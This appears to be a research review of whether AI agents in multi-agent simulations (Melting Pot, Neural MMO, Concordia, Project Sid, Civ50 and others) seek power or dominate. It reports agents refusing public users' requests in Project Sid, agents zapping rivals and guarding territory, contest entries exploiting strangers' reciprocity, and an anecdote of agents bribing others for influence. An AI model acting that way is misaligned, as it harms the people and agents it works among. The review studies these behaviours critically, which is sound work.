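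The maps that show each population in its own area record only where agents went, which is not enough to establish a dominance hierarchy. They would look much the same whether one population had driven another off the best land or both had moved to where the food was uncontested. The 2021 runs without combat show that crowding alone can spread agents out, and agents that keep apart have few chances to establish who gives way to whom. The 2019 agents also had no memory of earlier meetings and could barely tell their neighbours apart, although weaker agents might still have consistently given way to visibly stronger ones. Later networks often had memory, so a researcher could look for a hierarchy in the records of their encounters.

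There is no good evidence of collusion either. In one 2021 experiment, Suarez and colleagues gave teams of four a shared reward. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from fighting each other and rewarded attacks on outsiders. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs, which the researchers did not consider very sophisticated. In later versions, separate teams could in principle work together to keep market prices high, but the competitions ranked entries by score and were not designed to test this.

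### EVE Online: a larger world, and mostly plans

Neural MMO imitates games in which thousands of people trade and fight for years. Google DeepMind now plans to do research in one of them, EVE Online, a space simulation launched in 2003. All its players share a single persistent world, where they run the economy, form alliances and fight wars. Tom's Hardware's *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG* puts the number of monthly players at about 250,000. Google has also bought a minority stake in the developer, Fenris Creations, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised on the deal.

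*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a post of 21 August, sets out DeepMind's aims. DeepMind wants agents that keep learning without forgetting old skills, remember things for much longer than current models can, and plan over weeks, months or even years. It also wants to study how large numbers of agents cooperate, compete and negotiate. The work will begin in an offline copy of EVE Online, away from live players. It will then move to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change, to study how people and agents coexist. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once their abilities are mature.

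Moufarek and Bolton describe only one finished product, Aura Guidance, a help system that uses DeepMind's Gemini model to answer newcomers' questions from players' past advice. They report no results from agents that trade, form alliances or fight. The offline copy will lack the live players who shape EVE's economy and politics, so the first experiments there will depend on what the agents build among themselves.

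## Melting Pot: trained agents in social dilemmas

In Neural MMO, food, combat, equipment and trade all affect one another, so it is often hard to tell why agents fought. Melting Pot grew out of much smaller games that DeepMind researchers built before Neural MMO. In these games, a few agents compete for the same apples, and the researchers can change one rule at a time.

### Gathering: removing a rival

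Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two trained agents on a small grid with a patch of apples. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits take the other agent out of the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is out.

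The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps under many combinations of settings and measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents fired often when apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences mostly appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

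After changing the world, they changed how much weight the agents gave to future rewards. Agents that gave them more weight fired more, probably because a shot takes time now and brings extra apples only later. This fits Harris and Suo's maze, where trapping the other agent benefited only far-sighted agents. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even far-sighted agents left each other alone, because sole control of the apples would not have let them pick any more.

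Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. There, larger networks made the wolves hunt together more often. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to the difficulty of the behaviours. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone, so extra capacity helped agents learn to be hostile in one game and cooperative in the other.

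The researchers also checked whether Gathering is a social dilemma. They took peaceful agents from the easy settings and aggressive agents from the harsh ones and played them against each other. Let R be each agent's average score when both are peaceful, and P when both are aggressive. When one of each plays, the aggressive agent averages T and the peaceful one S. The game is a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents have a reason to be aggressive, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). A game that meets these conditions over many steps, rather than in a single choice, is called a sequential social dilemma.

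Most versions of Gathering that passed were prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets. The Neural MMO results on foragers and fighters don't include this comparison.

### Abundance, collapse and territory

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a commons, a shared resource that collapses if agents take too much. Its apples, unlike those in Gathering, can stop growing back. When an empty spot has more than four apples nearby, an apple has a 10 percent chance of regrowing there at each step, so the average wait is 10 steps. With three or four apples nearby the average wait is 20 steps, and with one or two it is 100. With none, nothing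 grows until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets. Agents can again fire a beam, and a single hit removes the target for 25 steps.

One agent's score reveals little about the state of the group, so the researchers followed four measures during training.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | All agents' rewards added together, divided by the number of steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards |
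| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents collect apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play, and not removed by a hit, at each step |

Sustainability is about 500 if agents pick apples at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode, and about 100 if they strip the map in the first 200 steps. With twelve agents, equality ranges from 1/12, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

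Learning went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, agents wandered, picked apples they came across, and learned that firing the beam brought them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful. In the second, the agents became too good at harvesting. At the worst point, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

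From around episode 1,500, the agents learned to remove competitors when apples were scarce, and they gradually began to do so when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. Agents in time-out can't harvest, so the fighting left fewer harvesters at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. When the researchers removed the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. The amount of fighting is therefore a poor guide to how well the group is doing. The commons recovered as a side effect of each agent trying to get more for itself, not because the agents had learned restraint.

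Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one agent in twelve. That agent learned to guard a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, who roamed over the rest of the map and stripped it bare. This is a clear case of domination by a trained agent, which was not explicitly rewarded for holding territory. However, the researchers had given it an advantage by arming no other agent. It is also unclear how much it harmed the other eleven, who might have run out of apples anyway, since groups without any beam tended to exhaust theirs too.

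To see whether the same thing could happen among equals, the researchers armed every agent and added walls that divided the map into regions. Rewards became more unequal when each region had a single entrance, which is easy to guard. The first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up on a map with four equal regions, but never did when one region was richer than the rest. An early lead didn't last when regions had more entrances or the map had no walls. The apples reset after every episode, so the leader could carry over only what it had learned.

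The incentives at the end of training also formed a dilemma. An agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to use it. But the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not use it.

### Testing agents against strangers

Agents that train together can adapt to one another's habits, so a high score may show only that they work well with their usual partners. Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot in 2021 to test how agents treat strangers. They give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

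A Melting Pot test scenario combines a substrate, which is the map and its rules, with a background population of players. Researchers can train their agents on the substrate however and as much as they like, but the agents being tested, called the focal population, never meet the background population in training. Each scenario also specifies how many players come from each group.

Resident scenarios put focal agents in the majority and test whether their conventions survive a few newcomers. In visitor scenarios, focal agents are the minority, which tests whether they can fit in with other agents' customs. A universalization test fills every place with copies of a single agent to reveal whether it depends on others to do the work.

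A scenario's score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the m focal players:

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)/m

The researchers then rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", which is trained for its own reward directly on the test scenario, with the background players present.

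Melting Pot's main score leaves out the background players' rewards, so it can reward exploitation. If a focal agent takes ten apples that a background player would have eaten, its score goes up and the background player's loss doesn't count. Leibo and colleagues also propose measuring the background players' average reward and how equally rewards are distributed among them. Both measures are more useful for detecting domination.

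The background players are trained agents too, often with a simple script added. For example, one type in Clean Up cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. No agent keeps training during a test, so a victim can fight back only if its training or script prepared it to.

### Apples, walls and a game of chicken

Commons Harvest comes in three versions, all based on the 2017 commons game. In the open version, a patch of apples survives only if everybody leaves the last ones alone. In the closed version, the apples are in rooms that one player can defend. In the partnership version, two players must cooperate to defend a room and trust each other not to strip the trees.

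In Territory, players claim parts of the map by colouring them and earn rewards from what they hold. They can divide the land peacefully, fight over it, or permanently destroy parts of it so that nobody can profit from them. In the Territory: Rooms version, walls separate the players at the start, which makes one way of sharing the land obvious. Eliminated players do not return during the episode.

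Chicken in the Matrix is based on the dare in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Eight players walk around collecting items that stand for "cooperate" or "defect". When one player zaps another, both get a reward that depends on the mix of items each is carrying. Neither can see what the other is carrying. The 2017 Gathering paper gives typical payoffs for chicken. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

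Suppose an agent carries three "defect" items and one "cooperate" item, which the game treats as a 75 percent chance of defecting. Under these payoffs, it earns an average of 3.75 from a player who carries only "cooperate" items, and that player gets 1.5. If it meets another agent like itself, each gets an average of only 1.125. An agent therefore benefits from bullying as long as most other players give way.

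### How the baseline agents scored

Leibo and colleagues tested three standard learning methods in two forms. In the selfish form, each agent learned from its own reward. In the prosocial form, the agents shared their rewards equally during training. On average, the selfish agents scored higher against strangers.

Stag Hunt in the Matrix shows one reason prosocial agents can do poorly. In a stag hunt, two cooperators do best, but a cooperator who meets a defector does badly. Prosocial agents trained with two of the methods did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so the defectors among the background players could exploit them. Another reason is that when all agents share a reward, each has more trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and some learn to do very little.

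Selfish training failed badly in other games. In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Even exploiters, which trained directly against the background players, did poorly in Clean Up and the open version of Commons Harvest. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the exploiters' selfishness in games that require cooperation.

The background players usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, which were trained to benefit others. In Chicken, the background players' average reward rose greatly, but inequality among them also rose slightly, probably because only some of them found a cooperative partner to exploit.

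*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and let players have different roles. Selfish agents again did better overall. Prosocial agents did better in the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest, in the prisoner's dilemma and, unlike in 2021, in Stag Hunt. The tests and the training setup had both changed since 2021, and either could explain the reversal. The simplest learning method also moved from last place to first, probably because the researchers had added a component that helps it handle rewards of very different sizes. These rankings are weak evidence about selfishness in general, and Agapiou and colleagues describe the scores as rough estimates.

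The rescaling can also mislead. In Coins, random play earns such a large negative score that all the trained agents look good by comparison, although none of them learned to cooperate. In some scenarios of Commons Harvest and Territory, the exploiter did no better than random, which makes the other agents' rescaled scores look too high.

Newer methods try to prepare agents more directly for playing with unfamiliar agents. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) store examples of how teammates and opponents behave, then use them to adjust the agent's network as it plays. They report better results than earlier methods with unfamiliar partners and rivals, in Melting Pot and two other sets of games. An agent that better understands how others behave could use that understanding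 to cooperate with them or to exploit them.

### The contest and the agents that recognised their own

*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, describes a public competition held in 2023. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested their agents on four games in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. On average, 26 submissions scored about 1.2 on a scale where 1 matches the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0.

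The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a fixed set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules for Territory: Rooms. At the start, each agent turned and fired its claiming beam in a set pattern, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a background player. The agents then claimed walls that were free or belonged to background players. From step 70, they broke through walls to reach more territory and attacked background players they could get to, while staying out of range of return fire.

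The program specified every part of this gang-like behaviour, in which agents recognise their own members and take everyone else's land. Other teams built similar incentives into training. One gave its agents 1 point for eliminating another agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall. A team called rookie reasoned that agents in this game should be "extremely aggressive", because eliminated players never return and a survivor can occupy a lot of land. This was sensible because the contest counted only the focal agents' rewards.

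A subtler case came from Clean Up, in a scenario where the background players clean the river if a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, then cleaned until the background players joined in. After that, the focal agents only ate apples while the others worked. This is exploitation in a simple sense, since one side gained by taking advantage of the other's willingness to reciprocate. The rules that several teams wrote for Clean Up also had agents line up to identify teammates before dividing up the work.

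Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked whether the highest-scoring entries were good at cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities they thought it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates how likely an entry is to have each ability, and how well it does in scenarios that require none of them. The high-scoring entries did better than the others mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

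Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit. This is plausible, but the estimates are rough, because only a few scenarios tested some of the abilities and several labels always appeared together. The model also doesn't separate agents that could not cooperate from agents that could but had no reason to.

### Language models in Concordia

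The next contest, held in 2024, used language-model agents and took place in Concordia, software that runs social situations in text. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Agents describe what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens and tells them what they observe. As in Melting Pot, the agents faced unfamiliar situations and partners, in both resident and visitor scenarios.

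The agents faced five kinds of situation. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over prices, and villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Contestants on a reality show play classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk between rounds. In the fifth, workers decide whether to strike. If enough do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but each worker can earn money by working while the others strike.

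All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they could improve only the harness around it. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a standard baseline called the rational agent. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

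Concordia's designers tried to close the gap in Melting Pot's scoring. In most of the scenarios, an agent can do well only if it finds an outcome that benefits others too. This makes the contest better at measuring cooperation, but a low score still isn't evidence of a wish to dominate. Smith and colleagues found selfish decisions, but also agents that got distracted or lost track of their goals, and they trace many of these failures to the small model, Gemma 2. It is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so we can't infer much from the 0.426 about how today's agents would do. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final 14, which suggests they had tuned their agents too closely to the practice set.

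Other researchers have put language models into Melting Pot's own games. For example, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares GPT-4 agents with people in Commons Harvest, and *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) tracks how long the apple patches survive.

### Short games with chosen conflicts

Melting Pot can show that agents fight more over scarce apples or lose out by trusting a stranger. It is much less suited to showing whether an agent would build up power over time, because its games are short and have few players, and the map resets after each one. An agent that has taken over every room in Territory starts the next episode with no more than anyone else. It can't use its winnings to buy better weapons, hire guards or change the rules to keep what it has.

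The designers also decide in advance where the conflict lies. They put in the beam, the room with one door and the river that someone has to clean, and then measure what agents choose to do. This answers the designers' questions precisely but leaves agents few ways to surprise them. The 2017 commons experiments came closest to being open-ended, because nobody told the agents to hold territory, but the researchers had still provided a way to exclude others and, on some maps, walls.

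*OpenSocialJax* (2026) loosens one of these limits. It runs language models in more open-ended versions of Clean Up and the apple harvest. After each trial, each model rewrites its notes into a short list of lessons and plans for the next one, so an agent can start a new trial with a plan for dealing with its rivals. But the agents can't talk to each other, so they can't negotiate a truce or openly organise against a bully.

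## Towns and Minecraft settlements: how roles and leaders form

Towns run by language models last longer than Melting Pot's games, and their residents can talk, so one resident can propose a plan for the others to follow. A resident who keeps setting the plan is the town's leader.

How an agent became leader matters to researchers studying power seeking. The agent may lead because it is better at the job than the others, because it can hurt those who disobey, or because its name came first on a list. It also matters whether the agent gains anything from leading, such as more food or less danger.

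### Smallville: a town with little to fight over

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) simulated a small town, Smallville, with 25 residents run by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each resident started with a one-paragraph description of its job and relationships, which the software split into its first memories.

The harness keeps a memory stream for each agent, a dated list in plain English of everything the agent has seen or done. The list soon grows too long to fit in a prompt, so the harness gives every memory a score and includes only the highest-ranked ones:

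score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5 percent for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so a memory keeps about 89 percent of its recency after a day and about 43 percent after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is new, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The harness rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and adds the three, so an old memory can still come up if it is important and relevant. If a neighbour promised to vote for an agent two days ago, the promise can resurface when that neighbour walks into the café.

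An agent reflects whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. The harness gives the model the last 100 memories and prompts it for three questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for conclusions, such as that a student named Klaus is dedicated to his research. The harness adds these conclusions to the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them.

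Planning keeps the agent's day consistent. The model first drafts the day in five to eight parts, then breaks these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent deciding what to do at noon, 12:30 and 1 o'clock may eat lunch all three times. As the day goes on, the harness repeatedly prompts the model to decide whether to change the plan because of something the agent has just noticed.

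Park and colleagues gave two agents an intention each, then ran the town for two game days. Isabella, who works at the café, wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and Sam wanted to run for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy, including Isabella and Sam. Isabella invited guests and got a friend to help decorate, and five of the twelve other agents who had heard about the party came.

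The researchers assigned Sam and Isabella their positions with a line of text, and neither agent had to compete for them. Isabella doesn't seem to have gained much from being the host. Other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and Isabella rarely said no, even though the ideas didn't match Isabella's own interests. Isabella later declared an interest in English literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the agents too cooperative.

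It would have been hard for an agent to become a tyrant in Smallville. A refrigerator could be empty and a bathroom could be occupied, but Park and colleagues describe no way for an agent to starve, steal or hurt anyone. A mayor would have had nothing to hand out and no way to punish opponents. The agents' good behavior is therefore very weak evidence about what they would do if power were worth having. The main experiment tested believability instead. It asked 100 people to rank how believable the agents' answers to interview questions were, and the full design ranked above every version with a part removed.

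### Project Sid: planted influence and a lot of maintenance

A year later, a company called Altera put much larger groups of language-model agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, craft, farm and fend off monsters at night. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent design in which about ten modules run at the same time, including ones for memory, talking, goals and physical skills. This lets an agent react quickly while a slower module is still running, but the modules may conflict. An agent may promise a neighbour a pickaxe, for example, while walking off to explore. To prevent this, a central controller receives a filtered summary of the modules' information, makes one decision and sends it to all of them. The designers choose what gets through the filter, and can make an agent very sociable, for instance, by always letting social information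 through.

To see whether agents would divide up work on their own, Ahn and colleagues put 30 of them in a village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent read a summary of what the others were doing and decided whether to change its aim. Afterwards, GPT-4o inferred each agent's role from its aims.

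The agents took on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly stayed in them. Their actions fit their roles, so guards crafted fences and farmers gathered seeds. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, which let agents keep track of each other's intentions, roles became more alike and did not last. This makes sense, because an agent that doesn't know its neighbours are already farming has less reason to choose a different job.

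Some of this order came from the prompt, in which the researchers told agents to keep their current aim unless they had none or had finished it. They had therefore partly asked for lasting roles. The roles also varied with the goal text. Villages told to create a military society produced scouts and strategists, and villages told to create an artistic one produced curators and collectors. These roles are jobs rather than ranks. A strategist might give orders, but the researchers tracked what agents in each role did and didn't track whether anyone obeyed them.

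A smaller experiment came closer to testing power over others. The researchers gave one agent, a chef, a limited supply of food to distribute among four hungry characters with different attitudes towards the chef. The chef gave more food to those it thought valued the chef most. Because the researchers appointed the chef, the result doesn't show how agents come to control food, but it suggests that an agent in control may reward its friends.

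#### Three agents and a tax

In the next experiment, 25 villagers lived under a constitution that required them to put 20 percent of their belongings into a community chest at each tax season. Three other agents were prompted to campaign for taxes in some runs and against them in others. Another agent turned everyone's feedback into amendments and held a vote, and the new constitution took effect halfway through the run.

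The 25 villagers paid about 20 percent in tax at first, whether the three campaigners were for or against the tax. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and payments fell to about 9 percent. With pro-tax campaigners, payments rose. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments did not change despite the campaigning, so the campaigners could change what the villagers paid only by getting the written rule changed.

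This is a striking amount of influence for so few agents, who had no way to force anyone. The researchers left out police to avoid added complexity, and the villagers paid the tax anyway. But the campaigners were following prompts to campaign, and they gained nothing obvious from winning, since only the villagers paid the tax.

Ahn and colleagues also placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster, in a world of 500 agents spread over six towns and the countryside. They counted agents as direct converts if they said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as indirect converts if they only said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours. This is good evidence that talk of the religion spread, but weak evidence that agents believed in it, because an agent that mentioned spaghetti while turning a priest down would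 count as a convert. The measure would also keep counting agents who later abandoned the religion.

#### How much the designers had to help

Project Sid became known for its simulations of 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the Minecraft server, and agents sometimes stopped responding. Its results on religion come from a single run with 500 agents. Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes leaders, priests and a few corrupt agents that bribed others for influence. The bribery would be relevant to power seeking, but it is only an anecdote, because the published experiments measured roles, taxes and the spread of ideas.

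Robert Yang, who led the project, told Science Focus that the team had to add mechanisms to keep the society from collapsing. Groups of agents would fall into endless rounds of polite agreement or get stuck on goals they couldn't reach. The designers were therefore partly responsible for the stability of these societies. Ahn and colleagues list the agents' lack of robust drives, such as survival and curiosity, among the project's main limitations. Agents that abandon their goals for polite conversation don't pursue anything steadily enough to test the instrumental convergence thesis.

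When members of the public joined the servers, some agents refused their requests and ran off, saying they wanted to do their own thing. Science Focus compares this to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, but that seems a stretch, because an agent that wanders away has not gained resources or control over the person. The agents may have been acting in character, since the prompts in the 30-agent experiments described every agent as independent and inclined to work alone.

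### Civ50: the first name on the list

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (October 2026) gives the clearest example of a leader who seems to have got the job by accident. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, published this set of experiments with Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent worlds for AI developers. In the Civ50 experiment, 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in a Minecraft survival world with one goal, "Build a thriving civilization." They could message each other directly, write files on a shared machine and look one another up in a directory.

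Ada was the first name in the directory. Other agents began asking Ada for approval, and Ada wrote a settlement plan for everyone to read. It included the locations of chests and shelters, a list of crops, and jobs for particular agents.

The other agents had no reason to think Ada was the most capable, since all 50 ran on the same model. Ada also seems to have had no way to force them; Y Combinator reports no threats or attacks. They probably chose Ada because they all wanted to coordinate and needed someone to coordinate with, and each could pick the first name on the list without asking the others. Ada's early messages and plans would then have given them a better reason to keep going back.

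This explanation rests on Y Combinator's reading of one run. A simple test would be to shuffle the directory and run the simulation again. If the new first name led, the order of the list would be the cause, but if Ada led again from the middle of the list, the name itself would be a more likely cause.

#### Trees, zombies and permits

The agents harvested nearly every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. New trees have to grow from saplings, so this is the same commons problem as in the apple games. Ada tried to solve it with rules in the settlement plan. Everyone was to save and replant saplings, leave unripe wheat alone and look for wood farther away.

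Twenty-two of the 34 deaths in the three hours came during the first night, before minute 20. A zombie chased down an agent called Rafe, who had been mining coal. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton, made fertilizer from the skeleton's bone and took it to the farm, where a spider killed Vera.

Death had only minor consequences in this world. An agent that died dropped what it was carrying, came back to life and was listed in a log of deaths. The agents still became much more cautious, and on later nights they crowded into shelters. After the third night, Ada told them to stop optional digging, building and distant scouting, and to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks." With 50 agents to feed and few out looking for food, the colony went hungry.

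The agents developed a kind of government around the shortage, with written rules, permits and appointed operators. An agent called Ines kept the ration ledger and approved withdrawals. About an hour into the run, Lorcan, whose food level was down to 3 out of 20, got permission to take one cooked cod from a chest, eat it and confirm the result. No other fish could be moved until the ledger was up to date. Four agents spent 11 minutes choosing the only agent allowed to fertilize a single wheat field, according to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments. In all, the agents sent about 5,900 messages.

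Ines was holding the food in the chest for the group, and there was very little of it, though keeping it there while residents went hungry looks a bit like hoarding. The permits look more like the result of agents trying hard not to duplicate work or waste anything. 林 (2026), in *研究揭AI代理群Minecraft困境*, writes that the researchers thought the pattern was similar to what they had seen among coding agents.

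It is unclear whether Ada gained anything. In one memo, Ada reported saving energy at a food level of 9, guarding the refuge, and being available for cooking and checking records but not for long trips. This spared Ada the kind of trip on which Rafe and Vera had died. But Ada was hungry too, and the memo mentions no extra ration. Ines, who controlled the ledger, was in a better position to benefit. Comparing Ada's and Ines's food levels with everyone else's over the three hours would largely settle whether either of them did.

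Ada's position fits the idea of a hierarchy, since other agents kept bringing requests for Ada to decide. It is much harder to call it power seeking, because a settlement of 50 needs some coordination, the other agents came to Ada, and Y Combinator describes no rival whom Ada had to push aside.

### GPT against Claude

The same researchers also ran Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team protects its own bed and tries to destroy its opponents'. Ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. 快科技 reports that the GPT team used more aggressive and complex tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended. When a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents identified the problem and shared a workaround, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks could not be broken and gave up.

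The second contest used Mindustry, a strategy game about building factories and defending them, with 50 agents on each side. GPT won six of the seven matches. The researchers compared the GPT team to a beehive, with finely divided tasks and constant messages, and credited this approach with steadier wins in a game that rewards quick reactions. The Claude team had something closer to a single leader, who reached decisions by fairly democratic consensus.

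That may be right, but seven matches is a small sample, and two evenly matched teams would produce a score at least this lopsided about one time in eight. The two models also differ in many ways besides how they organise, including how well they cope with broken tools, so the results can't show that Claude lost because it had a leader. Aggression in Bed Wars also doesn't suggest a desire to dominate, since the point of the game is to destroy the other team's bed.

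The contests are more useful as a check on Civ50. GPT-6.1 Sol agents gathered around Ada in the settlement but worked like a hive in Mindustry. If the descriptions are accurate, these agents don't always follow a single leader. Whether they do depends on the world and the goal, and perhaps on details as small as the order of a list.

### Four agents and a dragon

In the same month, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) reported a much more successful team in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They gave four agents from Google DeepMind one objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs, talked through the game's chat and kept shared notes. Their instructions left them to decide how to share the work. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

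Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour. Another agent, auratian, replied within a minute with a different plan. The dispute ended there, and the team quickly settled into roles. One agent looked for food and beds, another dug for diamonds, janesick made tools and auratian prepared a portal to the next part of the game.

Faldor and colleagues don't identify a leader, and influence seems to have shifted to whichever agent had worked something out. The dragon kept returning to full health until auratian noticed that crystals on top of tall pillars were healing it, and found a way to climb up and smash them. Early in the run, gyldenia discovered a quirk in the crafting software and told the others how to avoid it. A helper function containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. Of all these worlds, this one gives the best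 evidence of influence that came from ability, or at least from being right about something useful.

The differences from Civ50 are large, especially once the figures are adjusted for the number of agents and the length of the run.

| | Civ50 | Dragon run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents | 50 | 4 |
| Length of run | 3 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Messages per agent per hour | About 39 | About 2 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | About 0.2 | About 5.6 |

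The dragon team died roughly 25 times as often as the Civ50 agents and kept going. At one point, all four agents jumped into the void on purpose, because dying was a quick way home and an empty arena would reset a stuck dragon. The Civ50 agents could have treated death as lightly, but they hid to avoid it.

The goals probably explain some of this. Killing a dragon is a clear result, and agents can tell which steps bring it closer. A thriving civilization has no clear end point, and keeping everyone alive in a shelter could look like progress. The number of agents matters too, because 4 agents make only 6 pairs that might need to coordinate, while 50 make 1,225. However, the runs used different models and harnesses, and Faldor and colleagues ran theirs on Easy difficulty, where hunger can't kill a player. There was also only one run of each, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

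The dragon team shared freely and put rare items in a common chest. When auratian drowned while carrying all twelve objects needed to open the final portal, two agents sent a third the exact location, and it recovered the objects with two and a half minutes to spare. A fifth agent watched for cheating and found none, and neither did the researchers who reviewed the logs. This is encouraging, but all four players had the same goal, so taking items from a teammate would only have delayed the win.

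### Authority without force

Ada's story can't show what usually makes an agent a leader, because it happened only once. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, using repeated runs and a numerical measure. They asked whether language-model agents would reproduce the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's picture of rural society, in which obligations are strongest towards close family and weaken as relationships become more distant.

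Each society had 18 agents (two clans of six, plus six agents without family) and ran for 30 rounds. In every round, agents formed communities with those they felt closest to and proposed how the others should divide their time among three products. Each agent then decided for itself how to work. The community pooled the goods and shared them according to members' preferences. An agent had more authority the more often others' final choices followed its proposals.

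Authority stayed unequal over the 30 rounds, and the agents who made the most proposals had the most authority. A statistical model that included the number of proposals explained about 70 percent of the variation in authority, compared with about 10 percent for one without proposals or communication. How much an agent communicated made no clear difference after accounting for proposals.

Agents seem to have gained rank by being willing to tell others what to do. But this is a correlation, and agents may also make more proposals because others have been following them. Force can't explain rank, because agents had no means of punishing anyone. Skill at the work can't fully explain it either, since authority was unequal even when all the agents had the same skills. Ada wrote the plans that everyone read, which may also have helped Ada stay in charge after the order of the directory helped put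 Ada there.

#### What the design built in

Ji and colleagues stress that they never told the agents about Fei's theory, but they did build a lot of social structure into the simulation. The agents had clans and a score for how close they were to each of the others, and these scores determined who worked with whom. After every round, prompts made each agent judge the others' emotions and morals and update its ties to them. The emotional ratings included how much status another agent was granting and how much power it was asserting. Having to think about power every round may make agents more likely to act as if it matters.

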